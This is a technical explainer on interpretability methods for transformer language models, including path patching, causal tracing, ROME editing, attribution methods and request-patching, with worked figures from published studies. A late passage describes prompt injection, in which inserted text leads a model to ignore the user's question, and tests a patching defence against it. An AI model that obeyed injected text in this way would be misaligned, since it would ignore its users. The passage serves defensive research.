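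Residual connections make recanting witnesses the norm in transformers. A component's output stays in the residual stream, where every later layer reads it, so almost every component lies on both a path through the next layer and a path around it. Each added attention layer or MLP doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 of each, giving $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, paths at a single token position, even without counting attention heads separately.

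Because there are so many paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test hypotheses about sets of paths. They specify which paths should matter, give the comparison input to all the others, and measure how much the output changes. They tried this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high probability. In the standard account, one head records at each position which token came before, and a later head, called an induction head, uses this record to find the token that followed the earlier "N" and copies it.

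They examined a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. On their scale, a hypothesis scores 0% if it does no better than ignoring the induction heads altogether, and 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%, so the routes it describes are real but carried less than a third of what the induction heads did in this model. Adding paths on which first-layer heads process the same tokens again raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing a match on several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. Adding a last set of paths, for one head's separate tendency to repeat any earlier token that tends to recur, brought it to 73.5%.

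### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This is still the technique's best-known use. The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the likely mistake is the subject, "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

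One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. For comparison prompts, Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the same sentence structure. No name occurs twice, so the prompt does not determine an answer. In both kinds of prompt the next word should be a name, so comparing them cannot reveal components that only predict that some name comes next.

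To measure the influence of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver, they proceeded as follows.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its comparison value and all other heads at their clean values. The MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, put the recorded value into the receiver alone, and let everything after it respond. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary run.

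Holding the other heads at their clean values blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head, but leaves routes through MLPs open. A "direct" path in this study may therefore contain MLPs, while McGrath and colleagues exclude them from the direct effect, so the same head could have different direct effects in the two studies.

A receiver can be the final residual stream or one of a head's three inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. They found three heads at the last position with large positive direct effects and two with large negative ones. They then searched for heads that affect the queries of the positive three, then for heads that feed into those, and so on back to the first layers. This gave a circuit of 26 attention heads in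 seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Writes at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | copy information about "John" one position to the right |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | mark the name as a repeat and record where it stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | supply the same signal by another route |
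| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

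Information about the repeated name moves between token positions in two steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads write a similar signal less directly, using information that previous token heads wrote at "went". The S-inhibition heads then move the signal from the second "John" to the final "to" and add it to the queries of the name movers, so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

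What exactly do the S-inhibition heads carry? It could be the name "John", or it could be the place where "John" first stood. Wang and colleagues built altered prompts in which one of these signals was right and the other was reversed or random, and patched the heads' outputs from them. Reversing the name alone cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position alone turned it negative, to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John". With both reversed it was −3.16. A simple sum fits all six combinations well:

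$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The heads therefore mainly pass on a pointer to a position. Lengthening the start of the sentence changed nothing, which suggests that the pointer is relative, such as a number of tokens back.

Direct logit attribution would have missed most of this. The first three groups write before the last position, so their terms are zero. The S-inhibition heads write at the last position, but they matter mainly because they redirect other heads.

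If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, as the account claims, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

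The model kept 87% of its original logit difference when Wang and colleagues set every head outside the circuit to its average over the comparison prompts. That figure covers attention only, because they left all the MLPs running. Replacing every MLP after the first layer with its average reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads account for how information about the names moves between positions, but not for what the MLPs do to it on the way. The study also did not determine how the induction heads, which usually promote the next token in a repeated sequence, come to supply a pointer here.

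Path patching takes a new set of runs for each sender and receiver. Attribution patching saves most of them by using gradients to estimate what a patch would do, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. Its extension to connections between components goes by the name of edge attribution patching. Both rely on a linear approximation, which is weakest where components interact, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports such interactions in this very circuit. (The "witnesses" in that paper are components held fixed during a run, and have nothing to do with recanting.)

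### Blocking attention between positions

Path patching requires the researcher to pick a pair of components and a comparison prompt. A cruder intervention, which requires neither, blocks one token position from attending to another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this attention knockout and uses it to find the layers at which factual information reaches the last position.

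The method extends the causal mask, $M$, which a head adds to its query-key scores before a softmax turns them into attention weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right)$$

Geva and colleagues block position $i$ from attending to position $j$ at a given layer by setting $M_{ij} = -\infty$ for every head in that layer. This makes the weight $A_{ij}$ zero. Each head's weights must still add up to 1, so the knockout also amplifies the remaining sources. For example, blocking the first position changes a head's weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

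Their prompts were statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They tested GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. Neighbouring layers could still move the same information if only one were blocked, so they blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and slid the window through the network.

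Stopping the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Stopping it from attending to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. This order held when the subject and relation swapped places in the sentence, so word order alone does not explain it.

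A large drop shows that the model needs some transfer of information between these positions in these layers, but it does not identify which heads are involved or what they carry. A small drop is harder to interpret, because information about the subject may have reached the last position before the blocked window, or may have travelled there through a word in between, such as "owned". Geva and colleagues blocked only attention from the last position, which leaves this indirect route open.

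Some later studies use the word "knockout" for a different operation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocks the entire output of an attention layer or MLP at a position. This measures how much the component contributes, whereas Geva's version measures whether the prediction depends on one position attending to another. The paper finds that, in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more to factual recall at the last subject token than the MLPs do.

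### Carrying an exact sum back through the layers

Direct logit attribution has an advantage over these interventions because its terms sum to the logit. Some recent methods try to keep this property while tracing contributions back to the input. For example, *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a "decomposed forward pass" to divide each vector in the network among sources such as the words of the prompt.

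DePass splits the residual stream at every position into one vector per input token, and these vectors always add up to the actual residual stream there. At the start, each token's embedding is attributed entirely to that token. To handle normalisation, DePass divides every vector by the scale from the ordinary run. It also freezes the attention weights, so attention becomes a weighted sum that can be applied to each vector separately.

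The MLPs are harder, because a neuron applies a nonlinear function to its total input, and the output of such a function has no natural division among the inputs. DePass fixes each neuron's output at its ordinary value and distributes it by a rule. If part $m$ contributes $a_m$ to the neuron's input, it receives the share

$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}$$

The shares add up to 1, so the parts still add up exactly to the stream in the next layer and, at the end, to the logit.

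Each share need not be a causal effect, even though the shares sum exactly to the output. Other rules would also give an exact sum but divide the output differently. Take a neuron that receives inputs of 2 and 1 from two parts and passes on their total of 3. The rule above gives the first part 2.19 and the second 0.81, while dividing in proportion to the inputs gives them 2 and 1. Hong and colleagues compared several alternatives to their rule. If the inputs are 2 and 0, their rule still gives the second part 12% of the output, or 0.24 out of 2, because $e^0 = 1$. Removing that part would not change the neuron at all.

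The attention steps come closer to being causal. With weights and scales frozen, a part's share of a head's output is exactly what would disappear if a researcher removed that part from the vectors the head copies and changed nothing else. But freezing the weights also hides every influence on where a head attends, and the indirect-object circuit depends on such an influence. Its S-inhibition heads act through the queries to make the name movers attend to "Mary". DePass would treat that attention as fixed and give the S-inhibition heads no credit for it.

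Hong and colleagues tested the method by intervening on the prompt. In Llama-2-13B-chat, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking those ranked highest by gradient-based or attention-based methods, both on factual prompts and on the indirect-object task. The methods differed much less when only the top-ranked tokens were kept. They also used DePass to find words in a prompt that activate an internal signal of untruthfulness. False statements in the prompt had reduced the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat on factual completions from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the words that DePass identified raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier masking method, though the earlier method did better for two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These experiments test causally which words matter most, but not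 whether a word with twice the share has twice the effect.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) works in the opposite direction with a method called UNPACK. It starts from the direct terms at the last position and passes the credit for each one back to the earlier components that produced it, repeating until all the credit reaches the input tokens. UNPACK also takes everything it needs from one ordinary run, including the attention weights, neuron activations and normalisation scales, but it does assign credit for where a head attends. At each attention step, it sends one third of the credit back through each of the key, query and value.

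On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, this version gave "Mary" the most credit 97% of the time, compared with 21% for a version that followed only keys. UNPACK also recovered the links that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. For example, when it traced back through the name movers' queries, it ranked an S-inhibition head first among earlier heads in the median case. Finding these links required knowing whether to look at the queries, keys or values, because the MLPs and early heads get large scores in the overall ranking by lying on so many paths.

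The exact sum causes a problem even here, because UNPACK divides credit in proportion to contributions that may have opposite signs. Suppose two components contribute 5 and −4 to a total of 1, and there is 1 unit of credit to pass back. Proportional division gives them 5 and −4 units, and over many layers such factors multiply until the numbers mean little. Chen and colleagues therefore never let the divisor fall below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. Here the divisor becomes 7.2, the shares are 0.69 and −0.56, and 86% of the credit is lost.

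Lowering this floor to zero made each division conserve credit exactly, but the results then matched a circuit that researchers already knew less closely. In a check on ten prompts with the floor at zero, "Mary" received more credit than the first "John" in 70% of cases and more than the second in 50%. With a floor of 0.2 or higher, both figures were 100%.

Chen and colleagues state that UNPACK shows what the model computed on a prompt, not what it would compute after a change. They did compare part of the method with interventions, cutting what a component sends to later attention layers or later MLPs in five Pythia models and measuring how much the models' predictions worsened. Within a layer, the size of this effect had an average rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.96 with UNPACK's scores for the strength of these connections. They checked the longer chains of credit against the indirect-object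 circuit, whose links Wang and colleagues had established by patching.

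## Mapping effects by layer and token position

Path patching works best when a researcher already suspects which components matter. Otherwise, the researcher can test every site in turn and map the results on a grid, with token positions along one axis and layers along the other. For each cell, the researcher patches the single clean activation at that layer and position into the comparison run and records the restoration effect.

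Each such map describes a single prompt, so researchers average the effects over many prompts. Because prompts differ in length, they group positions by their role in the sentence, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt.

### Causal tracing

The best-known maps come from Meng and colleagues, who used a method they called causal tracing to investigate where GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, recalls facts. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

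1. Run the prompt, save all the activations and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run the same prompt again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, so the model can barely tell which subject it is reading about.
3. Repeat the noised run, but put back one clean activation at one layer and position.

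The noised run replaces a run on a comparison prompt, so the researcher doesn't need to find a second subject with the same number of tokens. However, the noise gives the model vectors unlike any it processed in training.

Meng and colleagues use "indirect effect" to mean the restoration effect, measured in probability and not divided by the total effect. They averaged the indirect and total effects over 1,000 facts the model knew, with ten noise samples per fact. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

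They made separate maps for residual states, MLP outputs and attention outputs. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so for those two maps they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time and plotted each result at the middle of the window.

| Restored | Position | Layer | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
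| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | Around 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | Varies | 1.6 at most |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | Around 32 | 8.0 |

The residual-state map has two regions with strong effects. One is at the last prompt token in the final layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was the other region, at the last subject token in the middle layers. MLPs have the larger effect at the subject, and attention does at the end of the prompt. This fits the attention knockouts of Geva and colleagues, in which blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers impaired the prediction.

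Meng and colleagues found similar maps in models with about 330 million to 20 billion parameters. In the two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2.

The windows limit how precisely these maps can locate an effect. The MLP value plotted at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, and the value at layer 18 shares nine of those ten layers. This overlap partly accounts for the smoothness of a peak, and the effect cannot be attributed to a single layer from the peak alone.

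Averaging also hides differences between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window for each prompt separately, that window raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6% on average. This was a gain of about 15 points, compared with 6.6 points at the best fixed site. Choosing the highest of many values inflates the larger gain, but the best site does vary between prompts. For a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive states are at "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric", and for one about the maker of Windows Media Player, they are at "Windows".

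### Where information is carried and where it is added

A map of residual states and a map of component outputs measure different things. Suppose a six-layer model completes "The Colosseum is in", and the landmark's name is a single token. The MLP at layer 2 uses the name to add the city to the residual stream at that position. Attention at layer 4 copies the city to the last position. No other component matters. The restoration effects, as shares of the total effect, are as follows, with layer 0 standing for the embeddings.

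| Restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual state at the landmark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual state at the last position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP output at the landmark | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention output at the last position | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The residual-state rows show that the information stays at the landmark through layer 3 and is at the last position from layer 4 on. These rows do not change at layer 2, where the model looks up the city, because restoring the name just before the lookup works as well as restoring the city just after it. The component rows mark both the lookup and the copying step.

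Restoring the clean residual stream at every position of any one layer restores the whole answer. Layer $l+1$ computes its outputs only from the streams $h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_T^{(l)}$, so if all of these have their clean values, every later activation and the output are the same as in the clean run. The size of this effect is therefore the same for every layer and cannot be used to tell which layer matters. A residual-state map can only show how the information is spread over positions at a given layer.

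The two residual values at each layer add up to 1 in the imaginary model, but they don't have to in a real one, because information spread over several tokens may be of little use until all of it is restored. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the single most effective state at the last subject token recovers 8.7 of the 18.6 points, just under half.

Adding residual values across layers makes no sense. The stream at layer 3 is the stream at layer 2 plus what layer 3 wrote, so the sum counts the same information again at every layer it passes through. Even in the imaginary model, the values add up to 7, which is seven times the total effect. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the final state at the last position must by itself return the full 18.6 points, so adding the 8.7 points from layer 15 gives 27.3, more than the total effect.

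The effects of different components can overlap, even though their outputs do not contain one another in this way. In the imaginary model, the MLP and the attention layer each restore the whole answer, because the attention layer copies what the MLP wrote.

Meng and colleagues also restored residual states at a subject token while freezing the MLP outputs at that position at their noised values. In the imaginary model, this would reduce the effect of the landmark's states at layers 0 and 1 from 1 to 0, because the MLP could no longer look up the city. The states at layers 2 and 3 already contain the city and would keep their full effect. The pattern in GPT-2 XL was similar but more gradual. States in the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLPs were frozen, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change. These results are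 better evidence that the middle MLPs' computation is necessary than the residual-state map alone, which would look the same if the information had only passed through those layers.

### Control patches in an audio-language model

A strong cell on a map could also result from patching itself. Peng and Nuchged (2026) ran checks for this in *Represented but Ignored*, which studies whether models that take recorded speech as well as text use tone of voice. Tone can turn "He is on the lilo" from a statement into a question.

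They first found the late layer where they could best read the tone from the residual stream. They then copied the state at the answer position from a run on one recording into a run on a recording with the opposite tone. In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers, they did this at layer 26. A state from a question moved the log-odds by 1.15 towards "question", and a state from a statement moved them by 1.15 the other way. Patching in both directions is a useful check, because a patch that merely damaged the computation would not be expected to push the output in opposite directions.

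As a control, Peng and Nuchged made the same replacement at layer 1, which changed the log-odds by 0.00 in both directions. This shows that not every swap at the answer position shifts the answer. The test is easy to pass, though, because little information from the recording can have reached that position by layer 1, so the state there probably differs little between the two runs.

A second control replaced the states at all positions of layer 26. The shifts were now uneven, 1.15 towards "question" and only 0.18 towards "statement". In Phi-4-multimodal, where the late layer was 25, both replacements pushed the answer towards "question", by 3.19 and 1.65. Peng and Nuchged say such results are expected when a patch replaces many states, and conclude that the relevant signal is at the answer position.

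But as argued above for full layers, an exact replacement at every position should reproduce the other recording's answer. These patches did not, perhaps because positions in two recordings rarely correspond one to one. The uneven shifts are therefore weak evidence about where the signal is. The same control is more informative when the prompts line up token by token, because any result other than the total effect then means there is a mistake in the code or the alignment.

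### The dispute over where facts are stored

Meng and colleagues went further and concluded from their maps that MLPs in the middle layers store facts in their weights. On their account, an MLP at the last subject token receives a representation of the subject and outputs properties that the model has memorised about it, and attention in higher layers then copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

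Meng and colleagues tested this by rewriting facts. An MLP computes a vector of neuron activations, $k$, then multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get its output. They treat $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is the key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ is the value stored under it. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), takes three steps to teach the model that the Space Needle is in Paris.

1. Record the neuron activations at the last subject token and average them over short texts that end in "Space Needle". This gives the key $k_*$.
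2. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token.
3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary over ordinary text, and including it in the formula keeps changes to existing memories as small as possible.

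Across 7,500 false statements, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME preferred the new answer nearly every time, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects that should not have changed, it still preferred the right answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with their maps as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

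That agreement was between averages, however. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also holds for individual facts. If it does, and causal tracing locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and computed the tracing effect at each layer for each fact, restoring five MLP layers at a time and keeping the highest value over all token positions. For many facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range where editing methods usually intervene. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

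At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The last layer had to be an exception because no attention layer follows it to carry its MLP's output from the subject to later tokens. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from that one layer.

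Hase and colleagues also found the same with scores for paraphrases and related subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second set of facts. They tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of the variance unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

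Tracing helped most when Hase and colleagues made the editing task closely imitate it, by fine-tuning the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject. Tracing then explained about 3% more of the variance, a small but reliable improvement. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer that does not hold the fact by overriding what other layers contribute. In the imaginary model above, the lookup happens at layer 2, but an edit to the MLP at layer 3 could write another city strongly enough to outweigh the first before attention copies the result at layer 4. Success at layer 3 would show that the edit changed the stream in time, but not where the model had stored the original fact.

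Meng and colleagues had themselves proposed a similar explanation. They conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers, citing evidence that changing the order of layers barely affects a transformer's behaviour. If they are right, a successful edit at one of these layers is weak evidence of where training put the fact. Hase and colleagues are less convinced. They cite evidence that swapping arbitrary layers does great damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

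Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the last subject token, which is also where ROME works best on average. But they argue that tracing measures which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing measures which changes to the weights can change the model's output. The maps therefore still describe activations, but ROME's success no longer confirms that they show where facts are stored.

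Researchers have continued to use the maps to choose where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested ROME and three later methods, all of which build on the finding about early and middle MLPs. It applied causal tracing to its two-layer toy model, found larger effects for the first layer's MLP, and then edited that MLP. This is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but it doesn't show whether editing the second layer would have worked as well.

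### Transplanting weights instead of activations

Activation patching cannot easily show where in a model training stored an ability, because a component's activation depends on everything computed before it. In the imaginary model, patching the attention layer's output restores the whole answer, although that layer only copies what the MLP looked up. An MLP's output likewise depends on input that earlier layers have already processed.

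Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, get around this by moving weights from one model to another. They need two models with the same architecture, one of which has been trained further and does something that the other does badly. They copy the weights of a single attention head or neuron from the trained model into the base model, run both on the same input, and measure how much of the difference disappears:

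$$E_w(c) = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{F(\text{base model with trained weights for } c) - F(\text{base model})}{F(\text{trained model}) - F(\text{base model})}$$

This applies the restoration scale to weights. A head that only passes on a signal from earlier layers will score low, because the base model's earlier layers do not produce that signal.

Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models. One instruction was to answer entirely in English capital letters. They computed $F$ from residual states rather than from the text the model wrote. They took the average difference between the trained model's states with and without the instruction, and measured how closely a model's state at a chosen site matched that direction.

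For comparison, they also patched activations from the trained model into the base model on the same inputs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods identified largely different components for the capital-letters task. Activation patching tended to identify attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to identify neurons in the early layers.

Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. The early neurons did better in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on. To check this, they traced back from each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest to the neurons that supplied it. On average over six instructions, weight patching had also found about 35% of those neurons, and 54% for the best-matching head.

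The study is relevant to the dispute between Meng and Hase because it measured a case in which the activations that matter are in different places from the weights that training changed. It did not test factual recall, though, and facts may work differently. The method detects only differences between two models, so a component that both models need and that further training left unchanged would score zero. The neuron rankings are less certain because Sun and colleagues mostly used a gradient estimate. Exact patching of every neuron took about 25 hours even for the smallest model. The estimate agreed with the exact method on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model but on only about half in the two larger ones.

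### Request-patching at the last position

Each cell in the maps so far measures how much a patch recovers one particular answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) designed prompts so that the model's answer after a patch also shows what kind of information the patched state carried. Each prompt contains context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about the story.

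Suppose the first prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. Variengien and Winsor copy the residual state at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer and position of the second.

| Answer after the patch | What the patched state carried |
|---|---|
| "Bob" | Nothing yet that changes the answer |
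| "Paris" | The request for a city, but not yet the city itself |
| "Valencia" | The first prompt's finished answer |

In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, all three results appeared in order. Patches before layer 13 left the answer as "Bob". With patches at layers 15 and 16, the model answered "Paris" as reliably as it answers ordinary questions, although neither prompt asked for the city of that story. With patches from layer 27 on, it gave the first prompt's answer. Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching. It indicates that the last position first receives the request and only later retrieves the answer from the context.

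They repeated the experiment with 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 sets of prompts that included translation, factual recall and programming. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these, patching at the best layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to right answers. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models. Patching also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with the question after it, so the state seems to represent what the question means rather than how the prompt is laid out.

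This order holds for whole layers but not for their components. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found attention heads that helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as "Cusco". Many sets of heads can therefore produce the same layer-level result, and a map of residual states would not distinguish between them.

Variengien and Winsor then used the separation as a defence against prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document leads a model to ignore the user's question. They inserted distracting text between a story and a question about its city. They also prepared one trusted prompt, without distracting text, that asked for the city of a different story. Patching the trusted prompt's state into the run with the distracting text, at the layer where request-patching works best, replaces whatever request that text had produced.

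| Model | Inserted text | Accuracy without patching | Accuracy with patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | None | 97% | 100% |
| Pythia-410m | Text effective against small models | 0% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-12b | None | 100% | 98% |
| Pythia-12b | Text effective against large models | 15.5% | 97.5% |

A person only has to check one trusted prompt and doesn't need to know the right answer for any of the untrusted ones. But the operator must know in advance what the user will ask, and the experiment covered a single question about cities. The patch also protects only the request. The model still reads the untrusted text at all earlier positions, so an attacker could still change the answer by adding a false statement about the city to the story.

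## How the comparison, the replacement and the score change the result

Variengien and Winsor could tell the request apart from the answer only because their two prompts asked for different things. If both had asked for the city, a state that carried only the request would have been much the same in both runs, and patching it would have had almost no effect.

Every breakdown has the same limit, because it divides up the difference between two conditions. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, its restoration and removal effects are both zero, even if the model could not answer either prompt without it.

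### What each comparison prompt can reveal

The model completes the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". This prompt could be compared with any of three others, assuming they all have the same number of tokens.

| Comparison prompt | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is located in" | Where the model looks up the city and how the city reaches the last position | Components that only read "located in" or favour place names in general |
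| "The Eiffel Tower is made of" | How the request for a place reaches the last position | Anything at the words "The Eiffel Tower is" |
| "My younger sister bought some new" | Components that handle the landmark, the request, the grammar or the topic | Which of these differences an effect comes from |

When only the relation changes, the causal mask makes the two runs identical up to the word "is". A map based on this pair would therefore be blank at "Tower", even though the model may look up the city there. When the whole sentence changes, a head that restores "Paris" may carry information about the landmark, or it may only promote place names in general.

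In the indirect-object task, the choice of replacement prompt affects which heads patching detects. The clean prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda first replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Patching one head at a time then detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, nearly every variant of patching they tried detected all three. They suggest that patching with the first edit traces information about which name is repeated, while patching with the second traces the names themselves, which the name movers copy.

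The induction heads in this circuit help detect that a name occurs twice. A name is repeated in both the original prompt and the edited prompt with the swapped name, so comparing the two misses much of these heads' effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by the effect of removing each one. Induction head 5.5 ranked second when the comparison prompt had three unrelated names, but all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 when it had the swapped name.

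A comparison can be useful even when the answer stays the same. "Mary" is still the right completion of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", so there is almost no total effect to divide. But the repeated name is now in a different position, and Nanda's *Attribution Patching* suggests using such a pair to find components that track position. Such components can strongly affect the answer, since reversing the position signal from the S-inhibition heads was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name.

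Patching also cannot show whether a component carries something that both prompts share. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave models a few word pairs illustrating a relation, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small", followed by a word to complete. Their comparison prompts broke the relation but kept the layout, as in "House → Cold, Eagle → Small". The heads they found this way also carried the layout. In Llama-3.1-70B, they summed the outputs of these heads on multiple-choice prompts about antonyms and added the sum to the model's activations on an open-ended prompt. In one example, this raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points but did not raise the probability of the antonym.

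Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs represent a relation similarly in every layout. In each of the four models, none of the top five heads by this measure were among the top five by patching.

### What to put in place of an activation

The replacement value also changes the result. Suppose a head writes two numbers at the last position. The first is 5 whenever the next word should be a place, and the second is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, so the head writes (5, 1) on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

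Replacing this output with zeros gives (0, 0), which removes both the city and the information that a place comes next. The average over equal numbers of Paris and Rome prompts, (5, 0), keeps what the prompts have in common, but the head doesn't write 0 as its second number on any of them. The head does produce the value from the Colosseum prompt, (5, −1), but the rest of the run still reflects the Eiffel Tower, and no prompt produces that combination. If the researcher adds noise to the embeddings instead, the head receives inputs unlike those in training and may write almost anything.

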